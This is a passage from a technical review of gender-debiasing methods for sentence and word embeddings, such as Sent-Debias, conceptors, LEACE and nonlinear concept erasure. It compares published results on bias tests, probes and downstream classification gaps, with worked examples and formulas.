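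The two premises don't need to have the same vector for this. The contrastive part even favors keeping them apart, because it counts the swapped version of a hypothesis as a wrong answer. In theory, MABEL can therefore reduce association bias while keeping gender information, unlike the method of Kenneweg and colleagues. But a plot by He and colleagues shows male and female terms moving closer together, so MABEL may still lose some of that information.

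He and colleagues considered SEAT unreliable and relied on other tests. One uses sentence pairs such as "The woman ate a bagel" and "The nurse ate a bagel", where neither sentence implies or contradicts the other. After fine-tuning on SNLI, the original BERT correctly labelled 87.9% of the pairs as neutral, compared with 88.3% for FairFil, 90.6% for Context-Debias and 97.7% for MABEL. FairFil had more than halved the SEAT average in its own paper, but He and colleagues' version barely helped on this test. MABEL may have had an advantage because it had already been trained on SNLI pairs. MABEL averaged 82.0 on GLUE, compared with 81.8 for BERT.

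In a separate comparison, removing the alignment loss lowered MABEL's result on the bagel test from 98.3% to 89.0%, and removing the contrastive loss lowered it to 88.4%, so both losses seem necessary.

### Subtracting gender directions from finished vectors

Sent-Debias needs no further training of the encoder. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

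1. Collect natural sentences that contain gendered words, from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit, film reviews and television dialogue.
2. Swap the gendered words to make a second version of each sentence, and encode both versions.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the k main directions of the differences between the two versions. This technique finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.
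4. Subtract the part of every new embedding that lies along these directions.

If the directions are v₁ to vₖ, each of length 1, and h is an embedding, the debiased embedding is

ĥ = h − Σⱼ (h · vⱼ) vⱼ

In the earlier example with six vectors, the swap changes only the first number, so v₁ is (1, 0, 0). The subtraction turns "man" and "woman" into the same vector, (0, 0.8, 0), and gives all four occupations an association score of 0. It does not change the third number, which also separates "engineer" and "programmer" from "nurse" and "receptionist".

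The published formula for the third step differs from this description in that it subtracts the average male embedding from the male sentences and the average female embedding from the female ones before computing the main directions. Taken literally, the formula would remove the average gender difference before the analysis could find it. Kenneweg and colleagues and Dolci and colleagues both describe the method in terms of differences between paired sentences, which fits the method's purpose better. Anyone who reimplements it should check which version the code uses.

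Cheng and colleagues tested FairFil on the same BERT model with the same training sentences, so the two methods are easy to compare. The first seven rows of the table give absolute SEAT effects. SST-2 tests sentiment classification, CoLA tests grammatical judgement, and QNLI tests whether the model can tell if a passage answers a question.

| Test | BERT | Sent-Debias | FairFil |
|---|---|---|---|
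| Names, career and family | 0.477 | 0.096 | 0.182 |
| Gendered terms, career and family | 0.108 | 0.437 | 0.076 |
| Names, maths and arts | 0.254 | 0.194 | 0.082 |
| Gendered terms, maths and arts | 0.253 | 0.194 | 0.124 |
| Names, science and arts | 0.636 | 0.540 | 0.235 |
| Gendered terms, science and arts | 0.399 | 0.075 | 0.204 |
| Average | 0.354 | 0.256 | 0.150 |
| SST-2 score | 92.7 | 89.1 | 91.6 |
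| CoLA score | 57.6 | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| QNLI score | 91.3 | 90.6 | 90.8 |

Sent-Debias reduced five of the six effects, but the effect on the career test with gendered terms went from 0.11 to −0.44, which is larger and in the opposite direction. It barely reduced the average of ELMo's six scores in the paper, from 0.35 to 0.33. The variety of sentences used to estimate the directions also mattered. BERT's average fell only to 0.298 when Liang and colleagues used simple templates like "This is a man".

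Liang and colleagues subtract the directions from every sentence, including ones like "she gave birth to me", where gender is part of the meaning. They acknowledge this drawback but had no reliable way to identify gender-neutral sentences.

How many directions to remove is also unsettled. Dolci and colleagues encoded more than 100 sentences and their gender-swapped versions with a Sentence-BERT model, and one direction explained 78% of the variance in the differences between the paired embeddings. But Klein and colleagues cite a 2020 argument that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions. Both can be true, since swapping pronouns may mostly move an embedding along one direction while stereotyped content affects many others.

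### Shrinking directions with conceptors

Sent-Debias removes a direction completely or leaves it alone. A conceptor instead shrinks each direction according to how strongly it appears in the vectors of gendered words. Yifei and colleagues collect n such vectors as the columns of a matrix X and calculate

R = XXᵀ/n

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and α is a setting that controls the strength, normally 1. The debiased embedding is (I − C)h. If λ is the average squared length of the gendered words' vectors along one of R's main directions, that direction keeps a share of 1/(1 + α²λ). With α = 1, a direction with λ = 9 keeps 10% of its length, and one with λ = 0.1 keeps 91%.

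This calculation uses the gendered words' own vectors rather than the differences between male and female ones, so it also shrinks directions that "he" and "she" share, including any common to all of the encoder's vectors. Such shrinking partly resembles whitening, which by itself changed many association scores in Ono and colleagues' tests. The right α also depends on the encoder. If an encoder scales every vector to length 1 and the gendered words' vectors also have that length, the values of λ add up to at most 1, so with α = 1 no direction would lose more than half its length.

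In BERT, conceptors lowered the average SEAT effect from 0.620 to 0.311, while Sent-Debias lowered it to 0.434. Conceptors also raised the GLUE average from 77.7 to 79.5. But Yifei and colleagues chose the source text and word lists based on their SEAT results, which favours their method. With other settings, the average SEAT effect was usually 0.35 to 0.40. Larger models improved less without this tuning. In GPT-J, a generative model, the effect fell from 0.940 to 0.833.

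Yifei and colleagues also tested how well BERT works out which person a pronoun refers to. The average gap between male and female pronouns shrank from 38.3 to 22.3 points. But the gap between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict one grew from 11.2 to 27.0 points, so by this measure the model relied more on stereotypes. They accept this as a trade-off between two kinds of bias.

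Scores from different papers can't be combined into one ranking. On the career test with names, the same unmodified BERT model has an effect of 0.48 in Liang and colleagues' paper, 0.93 in Yifei and colleagues' and 1.04 in Kaneko and Bollegala's. These differences are as large as many of the reported improvements, and they presumably come from how each group computed the embeddings and ran the test.

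### Cost, access and word lists

The methods differ greatly in what they cost and in how much access to the encoder they need.

| Method | What it changes | Access needed | Reported data or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual augmentation | Encoder | Model weights | 36 hours on Google's TPU chips for one version |
| Edited sentence pairs | Encoder | Model and its training pairs | Retraining on about 570,000 pairs |
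| Context-Debias | Encoder | Model weights | About 88,000 sentences, one GPU |
| Contrastive word pairs | Encoder | Model weights | 20,000 sentences, 400,000 training steps |
| MABEL | Encoder | Model weights | 134,000 sentences, under 8 hours on one GPU |
| FairFil | Filter added after the encoder | Embeddings | About 183,000 sentences |
| Sent-Debias | Finished embeddings | Embeddings | One principal component analysis |
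| Conceptors | Finished embeddings | Embeddings, plus word vectors | One matrix calculation |

Customers of a closed commercial model get only finished embeddings, so they can't use methods that change the encoder. Sent-Debias and the simpler version of FairFil work without modification, but the full version of FairFil also needs a vector for each gendered word. Yifei and colleagues did not test OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 because it doesn't provide vectors for individual words in context. One could build a conceptor from whole-sentence embeddings instead, but that would be a different method from the one they tested.

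Changing the encoder means encoding every stored document again. Subtracting bias directions from embeddings takes much less computation, and a search engine that ranks by dot product only needs to do it to the query. The debiased query is perpendicular to the removed directions, so the documents' components along those directions don't affect the score. But developers need to estimate the directions again each time they fine-tune the encoder.

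All the methods depend on lists of gendered words, and the results vary with the list. Yifei and colleagues got the most consistent results by combining separate conceptors for common gendered terms, rarer terms and first names. Even a long list misses some cues to gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues could still predict gender from biographies with names and pronouns removed, and a program that swaps gendered words leaves many of the remaining cues unchanged. The lists also pair male words with female ones, so they don't cover non-binary people.

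### Newer embedding models

None of these results covers encoders adapted from large language models. Hossain and colleagues' paper is recent, but the four model families it tests date from 2018 and 2019. Developers could apply the subtraction in Sent-Debias to vectors from Qwen3 Embedding or Gemini Embedding 2, and those who train encoders on text pairs could add gender-swapped copies or an alignment loss like MABEL's. Separate tests are needed to measure how much bias this would remove and how much it would reduce search quality.

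The reported task scores don't reliably show how much debiasing damages the vectors, because nearly all of them come from fine-tuning the whole model or training a classifier, and such damage affects these uses less than it affects search. Dolci and colleagues included one similarity test that requires no further training. In that test, the correlation with human ratings stayed at about 0.68 with edited sentence pairs and fell to 0.63 with hard-debiased GloVe vectors.

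## Whether debiasing removes gender information or conceals it

A debiasing method can lower a SEAT score without removing the gender information that produced it. To tell removal from concealment, researchers examine what can still be recovered from the debiased vectors. Some of the standards they apply are much stricter than others.

### Three standards of removal

The weakest standard is an association score of zero, which means only that the chosen words are equally close, on average, to the chosen male and female terms.

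A stronger standard is that no linear probe can detect gender in the embeddings. A probe is a classifier that researchers train on embeddings to find out whether they contain a given piece of information. They fit it to some labelled embeddings, test it on others and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the more common label. A linear probe, such as logistic regression, can use only a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding.

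Under the strictest standard, gender information has been removed only if no probe can recover it. This requires the embeddings of texts about men and texts about women to have the same distribution. One successful probe shows that the information is still there, but experiments can't establish that it has been removed, because another classifier or more training data might succeed where earlier probes failed.

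The earlier example with six vectors shows how much the standards differ. Deleting the first coordinate, as Sent-Debias would, makes "man" and "woman" identical and reduces every association score to zero, but the third coordinate still separates the two stereotypically male occupations from the two female ones. The cosine between "engineer" and "programmer" is almost 1, compared with 0.41 between "engineer" and "nurse".

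No probe could tell "man" from "woman" in this example, because their vectors are identical. A probe for a person's gender can therefore give different results from a probe for the stereotype attached to a neutral word, and studies differ in which they use.

### Stereotypes in debiased word vectors

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested two debiasing methods for word vectors. Hard-debiasing removes the gender direction from neutral words. The other method, a version of GloVe, concentrates gender in the last coordinate during training so that users can drop it. Gonen and Goldberg took words that had leaned strongly male or female before debiasing, excluded words like "mother" that are gendered by definition, and tried to recover the original lean from the debiased vectors.

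They first split the 1,000 most biased words into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors without seeing any labels. They then trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. Finally, they counted the male-leaning words among each profession's nearest neighbours and correlated the count with the profession's original bias.

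| Test | word2vec | After hard-debiasing | GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words grouped by original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation for professions | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Most of the original gender bias was recoverable because removing one direction barely changes how similar most pairs of words are. For example, "nurse" moves away from explicitly female words but stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

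Topic probably explains part of this result. The male-leaning words included "training_camp" and "knee_surgery", and the female-leaning ones included "breastfeeding" and "watercolors". Sports terms would group together in any useful embedding, and anyone who knows what the words mean could guess which gender they lean toward. An encoder that prevented such guesses would lose much of the difference in meaning between "nurse" and "engineer".

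Gonen and Goldberg reply that discrimination is more likely to work through these indirect links than through the words "he" and "she". A CV classifier that is never given applicants' gender can learn to score some typically male words higher, and then do the same for other typically male words. They also found associations that are harder to explain by topic. When they repeated the career, maths and science tests with first names instead of gendered words like "girl" and "brother", all three stereotypes remained significant at the 5% level after either debiasing method.

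### Three methods, two measures and a probe

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, carried out a similar investigation with transformers. They took versions of BERT-large and ALBERT-large debiased with counterfactual augmentation, Context-Debias or Sent-Debias, and first compared two existing bias measures. One was SEAT, applied to the vectors of single words. The other, the log probability bias score, uses a model's predictions for the gap in sentences such as "_ is a doctor":

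|log [P(she | sentence) / P(she)] − log [P(he | sentence) / P(he)]|

Dividing by the prior probabilities P(she) and P(he) corrects for a general tendency to predict one pronoun more often.

They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the vectors of female words like "she" from those of male words like "man". After checking it on gendered words left out of its training, they applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer", taken from sentences with no gendered words. In the table, probe accuracy is the share of these stereotyped words that the probe assigned to the stereotypical gender. Confidence is the average distance of its predicted probability from 0.5. The last column is the true positive rate gap in Bias in Bios.

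| Model and method | SEAT effect | Log probability score | Probe accuracy | Probe confidence | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 1.68 | 1.30 | 78% | 0.20 | 0.135 |
| BERT, Context-Debias | 0.26 | 1.65 | 62% | 0.16 | 0.140 |
| BERT, Sent-Debias | 1.68 | 0.51 | 76% | 0.02 | 0.132 |
| BERT, augmentation | 1.15 | 0.41 | 75% | 0.16 | 0.132 |
| ALBERT, original | 1.72 | 0.87 | 83% | 0.33 | 0.138 |
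| ALBERT, Context-Debias | 0.24 | 1.34 | 63% | 0.19 | 0.137 |
| ALBERT, Sent-Debias | 1.72 | 0.19 | 82% | 0.02 | 0.145 |
| ALBERT, augmentation | 1.17 | 0.65 | 63% | 0.12 | 0.142 |

SEAT and the log probability score contradict each other. Context-Debias removed most of the bias measured by SEAT but made both models more biased by the log probability score. Sent-Debias removed none of the bias measured by SEAT but was among the best methods by the log probability score. Tokpo and colleagues consider the log probability score a poor fit for Sent-Debias, which edits the model's output vectors but not its inner layers. Sent-Debias subtracts gender directions, so its unchanged SEAT scores are also odd. One possible reason is that it estimates those directions from whole sentences, while this version of SEAT uses single words.

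#### Lower confidence, same answer

After Sent-Debias, the probe still assigned 76% of the stereotyped words to the expected gender in BERT and 82% in ALBERT, almost as many as before. Its confidence, however, fell to 0.02, which corresponds to predictions such as 52% female. The vectors had moved close to the boundary between male and female but had mostly stayed on the same side. A classifier trained on them later can undo this shrinkage by using larger weights. If a coordinate shrinks from ±1 to ±0.01, a weight 100 times as large restores its full effect.

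The same argument applies to conceptors, which shrink directions without removing any completely. A linear classifier can compensate exactly with larger weights, at least if its training doesn't penalise them, so conceptors don't remove information in the strict sense.

Context-Debias did better on the probe, with accuracies of 62% and 63%. The lists contain 21 female stereotypes and 30 different male ones, so always answering "male" would be right for 59% of the words if each counted equally. Context-Debias may therefore have left little gender information for this probe to detect, at least in these words, which come from the lists it uses in training. Tokpo and colleagues report tiny p-values for every version, but these come from a t-test on the average of 100 random regroupings of the words. More regroupings would make the p-values smaller, so they are a poor guide to the strength of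 the evidence.

#### Two classification tasks

Tokpo and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on two tasks. The first was to predict occupations from Bias in Bios, limited to the seven most female and seven most male. None of the three methods changed the true positive rate gap by more than 0.007, well within the error margins of 0.02 to 0.03. The second task was to recognise toxic online comments, where BERT's gap was 0.044 without debiasing, 0.047 with Context-Debias, 0.055 with augmentation and 0.074 with Sent-Debias.

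Adding gender-swapped copies of the task's own training examples helped more on the toxic comments, where it cut BERT's gap to 0.027. On the biographies it cut the gap only to 0.122, a change again within the error margins.

Sent-Debias did make the classifier much less sensitive to gendered words like "she". When the researchers swapped these words in a biography, BERT's predicted probability for an occupation changed by 0.051 on average before debiasing and by 0.007 afterwards. Yet the gap between men and women stayed the same, so it must come largely from other differences between their biographies. This fits De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that deleting names and pronouns shrinks the gap without closing it.

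The weak results apply to fine-tuned models, whose weights keep changing after debiasing. Fine-tuning on biographies in which most nurses are women can teach a model to associate nursing with women again. A classifier trained on frozen embeddings can't alter the vectors, so it is a fairer test of methods that aim to remove information permanently.

### Repeated nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method designed to prevent linear probes from recovering gender. The method trains a linear classifier to predict gender, takes its weight vector w, and subtracts each embedding's component along w, as Sent-Debias does with its gender directions. This projects the embeddings onto the nullspace of w, the set of vectors whose dot product with w is 0. The method then trains a new classifier on the projected embeddings, removes its direction too, and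 repeats until new classifiers do little better than chance.

One round of projection is usually not enough. Suppose the embeddings of texts about women average (1, 0.5) and those of texts about men average (−1, −0.5). If the second coordinate is very noisy, the first classifier will rely almost entirely on the first coordinate, with w close to (1, 0). After the projection, the averages still differ in the second coordinate, at about 0.5 and −0.5, and the next classifier can use that difference.

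Removing the direction between the two averages, here (2, 1), would have made them equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared this single projection with 35 rounds of nullspace projection. Linear probes performed about equally badly after both methods, and the single projection changed the words' nearest neighbours less. The 35 rounds gave better WEAT scores, but most of their effects came after linear probes had failed, so the paper doubts that the extra rounds remove subtler forms of bias. Each round also shortens the vectors, and *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that enough rounds would reduce them to zero.

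### LEACE and the theorem on equal means

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved exactly when linear probes fail. Let μ_F and μ_M be the average embeddings of texts about women and about men. No linear classifier can predict gender with a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if

μ_F = μ_M

Convex losses include the logistic loss, which logistic regression minimises. An equivalent condition is that every coordinate of the embedding has zero covariance with gender.

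The proof has two halves. First suppose that the averages are equal. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so any linear classifier gives men and women the same average score. For a convex loss, the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score (Jensen's inequality). The classifier therefore does no better than a constant guess that gives everyone that average score.

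Now suppose that the averages differ, and start from the best constant guess, p, the share of texts about women. Giving the classifier a small weight vector w changes the logistic loss by approximately

−p(1 − p) w · (μ_F − μ_M)

If w points along the difference between the averages, this change is negative, and the classifier does better than the constant guess. Equal averages are therefore necessary as well as sufficient.

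Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new vectors:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, W is the whitening matrix (the pseudoinverse of Σ^(1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix) and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which reverses the whitening. P projects onto the directions that are correlated with gender after whitening. With two genders and an invertible Σ, the formula simplifies to

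r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where δ = μ_F − μ_M. LEACE moves every vector along the line between the averages, by an amount that depends on how female or male the vector looks to a linear classifier. It needs gender labels to estimate δ but not to process new texts.

For embeddings of length 1, linear erasure also guarantees association scores of zero. A word's average cosine with the female texts minus its average cosine with the male ones equals its dot product with μ_F − μ_M, and erasure makes the two means equal. However, LEACE changes the vectors' lengths, and rescaling them to length 1 can make the averages unequal again. For example, the male vectors (2, 1) and (0, 1) have the same average as two female vectors at (1, 1). After rescaling, the male average is about (0.45, 0.72) and the female average is about (0.71, 0.71). The guarantee therefore may not hold in a search engine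 that uses cosine similarity.

### Four points with equal means

Suppose two texts about men have the embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two texts about women have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so linear erasure already holds and LEACE changes nothing. Logistic regression gives every text a 0.5 probability of being about men. But the absolute value of the coordinates' sum, |x₁ + x₂|, is 2 for both texts about men and 0 for both texts about women, so a nonlinear classifier such as a small neural network can classify every text correctly.

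The theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to the accuracy of every linear rule, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. The linear rule "male if x₁ + x₂ is above 1" gets three of the four texts right, whereas a constant guess gets two. Ordinary training would not find this rule, because it minimises a convex loss.

### Nonlinear erasure

To defeat nonlinear probes, a method has to match the whole distributions of male and female embeddings, not only their averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with a method called LEOPARD. It learns which directions to keep by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy:

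MMD² = mean k(m, m′) + mean k(f, f′) − 2 mean k(m, f)

Here m and m′ are male embeddings, f and f′ are female ones, and k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) measures how close two vectors are. For this k, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With σ² = 2, the four points above have a discrepancy of about 0.40, even though their averages are equal. LEOPARD works best when LEACE first removes the difference in averages. The number of dimensions LEOPARD keeps is adjustable.

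*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses a related measure of statistical dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Its method, Obliviator, trains a neural network whose output depends as little as possible on gender and as much as possible on the original embedding. A second step makes the useful information in the output easier to find, and the method repeats both steps several times. A supervised version also uses occupation labels to decide what to keep.

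Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, a paper from October, train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a vector and rebuild it. The encoder e turns the embedding x into a new vector z. The decoder d then has to rebuild x from z and the gender label c. Training minimises

L = mean ‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ HSIC(z, c)

where λ sets the strength of the erasure. Because the decoder receives the gender separately, z doesn't have to contain it, and the second term penalises z if it does. Everything else in x has to pass through z to be rebuilt.

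The table gives results for Bias in Bios, with gender accuracy measured by nonlinear probes. About 54% of the biographies are of men, so always guessing "male" would be right about 54% of the time. The Obliviator figures are approximate and come from Simai and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | Language model | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | BERT | 99.4% | 80.0% |
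| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | BERT | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | BERT | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator | BERT | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, supervised | BERT | 56% | 61% |
| Autoencoder | BERT | 56% | 74% |
| Autoencoder | GPT-2 | 58% | 70% |
| Autoencoder | DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% |
| Autoencoder | Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% |

The autoencoder keeps far more occupation information than the other methods at the same gender accuracy. Simai and colleagues reported the best of five training runs for each method, so all their figures are somewhat optimistic. They also tried to predict gender from the autoencoder's BERT vectors with three other kinds of classifier, and none exceeded 57% accuracy.

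Their proof that no probe can succeed assumes that z and gender are perfectly independent, which training only approximates. They tested for remaining dependence on another dataset, where the attribute was the dialect of tweets, used as a proxy for race. With samples of 1,000 tweets, they found none in 20 attempts on either of two tasks. With 5,000, they found it in 13 of 20 attempts on one task and 10 of 20 on the other, while chance alone would produce about one detection in 20. The dependence is weak, but someone with enough data could detect it.

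Simai and colleagues also show why a debiasing method should be impossible to reverse. In an experiment on toxic language, they compared ways of shifting a model's internal vectors from toxic to non-toxic. After one linear method, probes identified the originally toxic texts with 71.3% accuracy. Reversing the published transformation raised this to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for untouched vectors. Accuracy on the autoencoder's compressed vectors stayed at 77.1%, because nobody can exactly recover what the compression discarded.

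All these results come from general language models, not from contrastively trained encoders like Qwen3 Embedding, and occupation accuracy is a poor measure of whether cosine similarity still works after debiasing. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested this on GloVe word vectors. With 125 dimensions kept, LEOPARD reduced the accuracy of predicting a word's gender lean from 100% to 51.8%, where chance is 50%. The correlation between cosine scores and human similarity ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64.

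### Why erasure costs occupation accuracy

Removing gender information unavoidably costs some accuracy if occupation and gender are closely related. Suppose that 80 of 100 women are nurses and 20 are engineers, while 20 of 100 men are nurses and 80 are engineers. A classifier that identified every occupation correctly would call 80% of the women and 20% of the men nurses, so its output would reveal a good deal about gender. If the embeddings contain no gender information, the classifier has to call the same share of each group nurses. If that share is 50%, it makes at least 30 mistakes in each group, so its accuracy is at most 70%, and no other share allows a higher accuracy.

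This ceiling limits the best possible accuracy, and a classifier that starts well below it may lose little. Akbari and colleagues found that supervised erasure reduced occupation accuracy only slightly with DeepSeek's embeddings. They take this as a sign that the usual loss reflects how a particular model mixes gender with occupation, not necessarily a real-world link between the two. The results for BERT partly support this interpretation. At the same gender accuracy, occupation accuracy is about 18 points higher with the autoencoder than with unsupervised Obliviator, so much of Obliviator's loss was avoidable, although a better encoder can't raise the ceiling.

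Complete erasure can even create a true positive rate gap. In the example, the most accurate classifier that labels half of each group as nurses recognises all 20 male nurses but only 50 of the 80 female ones. This may be one reason gaps survive strong erasure. When LEOPARD kept 50 dimensions, gender accuracy was close to that of always guessing the same gender, but the typical gap (the root mean square over occupations) had fallen only from 0.156 to 0.082. Some of the remaining gap could also be noise from rare occupations.

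He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, analyse the same conflict for linear erasure. Suppose male and female nurses have the same average embedding μ_N, and male and female engineers have the same average μ_E. The overall averages for women and men then differ by

μ_F − μ_M = (0.8 − 0.2)(μ_N − μ_E)

LEACE gives men and women the same average embedding. That is possible only if nurses and engineers also have the same average, in which case a linear classifier can't tell them apart, or if men and women in the same occupation no longer have the same average. So a method can't equalise the genders both overall and within each occupation without destroying the linear signal for occupation.

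He, Li and colleagues therefore propose equalising the averages only within each group that shares a task label, in this case an occupation. The embeddings would still indicate that a nurse is probably a woman, but only through her occupation. This version requires labels for both gender and occupation, and it is fitted to one task, whereas a general-purpose encoder has to serve many.

### Is linear erasure enough for linear models?

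Defenders of linear erasure can reply that it only needs to work against the classifiers people use. Many systems apply logistic regression to frozen embeddings, and such a classifier can't multiply coordinates to solve the four-point example. Belrose and colleagues add that neural networks seem to represent many features in linear subspaces, so nonlinear erasure may not be necessary even for them.

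The reply is sound if the only aim is to stop logistic regression from predicting gender. Even then, the guarantee is exact only for the texts used to fit LEACE. New texts have slightly different averages, and the difference may be larger if a company fits LEACE on biographies and applies it to CVs.

For decisions about something other than gender, the reply is much weaker. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, t and g. Let t be 1 for nurses and 0 for engineers, and let g be 1 for women and −1 for men. With the numbers of nurses and engineers above, women average (0.8, 1) and men average (0.2, −1). After LEACE, the only information left for a linear classifier is t − 0.3g, which has an average of 0.5 for both genders:

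| Group | People | t before LEACE | t − 0.3g after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 80 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Male nurses | 20 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Female engineers | 20 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Male engineers | 80 | 0 | 0.3 |

A cutoff of 0.5 still separates nurses from engineers, but female nurses now average only 0.2 above it, compared with 0.8 for male nurses. Real embeddings scatter around these averages, so the classifier would miss more female nurses than male ones. A classifier that used t alone would have treated them equally. Linear erasure has therefore created a gap between female and male nurses, even though the system is purely linear. The two largest groups, female nurses and male engineers, are also now the hardest to tell apart.

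He, Li and colleagues tested LEACE on image embeddings from four vision models, using 85 pairs of facial attributes. They treated one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as sensitive. After LEACE, the sensitive attribute was still detectable among images with the same task label in all four models. The difference between probe results overall and within a task label grew with the correlation between the two attributes. They did not test text embeddings, but the algebra is the same for any vectors.

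The results for BERT don't fit the argument from linear subspaces well either. When Saillenfest and Lemberger applied LEACE and then LEOPARD, they had to discard all but 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions to reach a gender accuracy of 55.9%. If the gender information had been confined to the single direction that LEACE removes, they would not have needed to discard so many more.

A provider of embeddings can't rely on a guarantee that holds only for linear classifiers, because it can't know whether its customers will use logistic regression, a neural network or nearest-neighbour search. A company that trains its own linear classifier doesn't have this problem, but it can also measure the gap in true positive rates between men and women directly. That gap is better evidence of how the system treats applicants than a probe's failure to predict gender.

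## Effects on classifying and selecting people

People often debias an encoder because they expect less biased vectors to lead to fairer decisions. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, call the underlying idea the bias transfer hypothesis. Yadav applies it to recruitment, where a candidate's ranking depends on how similar their CV is to the job posting, so gender associations in the vectors can push qualified women down the list before any other rule applies.

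The argument has three premises: the vectors contain gender information or associations, the model that makes the decision uses them, and reducing them in the vectors reduces their effect on the decision. For example, a linear classifier with weights w gives an embedding x the score w · x + b. If changing a text from male to female wording moves its embedding by s, the score changes by w · s. This change is zero if s is zero or if w is perpendicular to s.

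Shrinking s helps only if the classifier doesn't compensate with larger weights. Probes have already shown that embeddings contain gender information, so the open questions are whether decisions depend on it and whether debiasing changes those decisions.

### Debiased vectors and a wider gap

*Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) tested hard-debiasing and "strong debiasing" on Bias in Bios. Hard-debiasing keeps the gender direction in words like "she", while strong debiasing removes it from every word, so pairs like "he" and "she" get the same vector. A recurrent network took the fixed GloVe vectors as input and predicted occupations. A probe then predicted gender from the network's final representation of each biography.

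| Input | Occupation accuracy | Average true positive rate gap | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard-debiased | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strongly debiased | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard-debiasing made the classifier less fair. Prost and colleagues propose that this happens because about 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small gender components act as noise that masks the few gendered words. Hard-debiasing removes this noise but leaves the gender information in the gendered words.

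For example, a biography of 20 words might have one gendered word, with a component of 0.5 or −0.5, and 19 others whose components are random with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gendered word shifts the average by 0.025, and the other words add noise with a standard deviation of 0.022. The sign of the average then gives the correct gender about 87% of the time, compared with 100% without the noise.

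This may not be the whole explanation. The network could also pick out "she" with its attention layer, the probe's accuracy rose by only two points, and the paper gives no margins of error. But strong debiasing and deleting gendered words both lowered the gap and the probe's accuracy, which suggests the classifier was using gender information. Most of the benefit of strong debiasing came from merging pairs like "he" and "she", which by itself reduced the gap to 0.080. Removing the gender direction without merging the pairs increased the gap to 0.103.

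### Association scores and performance gaps

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether WEAT scores predict bias in applications. They made word2vec and fastText vectors more or less biased in two ways. One method removed up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that fit or contradicted stereotypes. The other moved selected word vectors closer together or further apart after training. For each set of vectors, they trained a task model and compared the WEAT score with the model's gaps in precision and recall.

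One task was coreference resolution, or working out who a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", the system has to link "she" to "farmer". The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with the coreference gaps for word2vec, but no significant correlation for fastText. For English hate speech detection, they had no overall relationship with the gaps. They correlated positively with the recall gap among vectors altered after training, but negatively among those altered through their training text. In Spanish, WEAT scores for gender never correlated positively with the gaps.

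Coreference is the task most similar to WEAT, since both depend on how closely career words relate to gendered words, while detecting abuse aimed at women depends on other vocabulary. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the task data. The correlations were then moderate to high for coreference but still weak or absent for hate speech. Even at a WEAT score of 0, the coreference system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, differed by about 0.1 between sentences that fit stereotypes and sentences that contradicted them.

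### Debiasing before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues tested the hypothesis on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. They altered the model and then fine-tuned all of it to predict occupations from biographies without pronouns. To measure intrinsic bias, they compared how strongly the model associated "she" and "he" with each occupation in sentences like "she is a surgeon".

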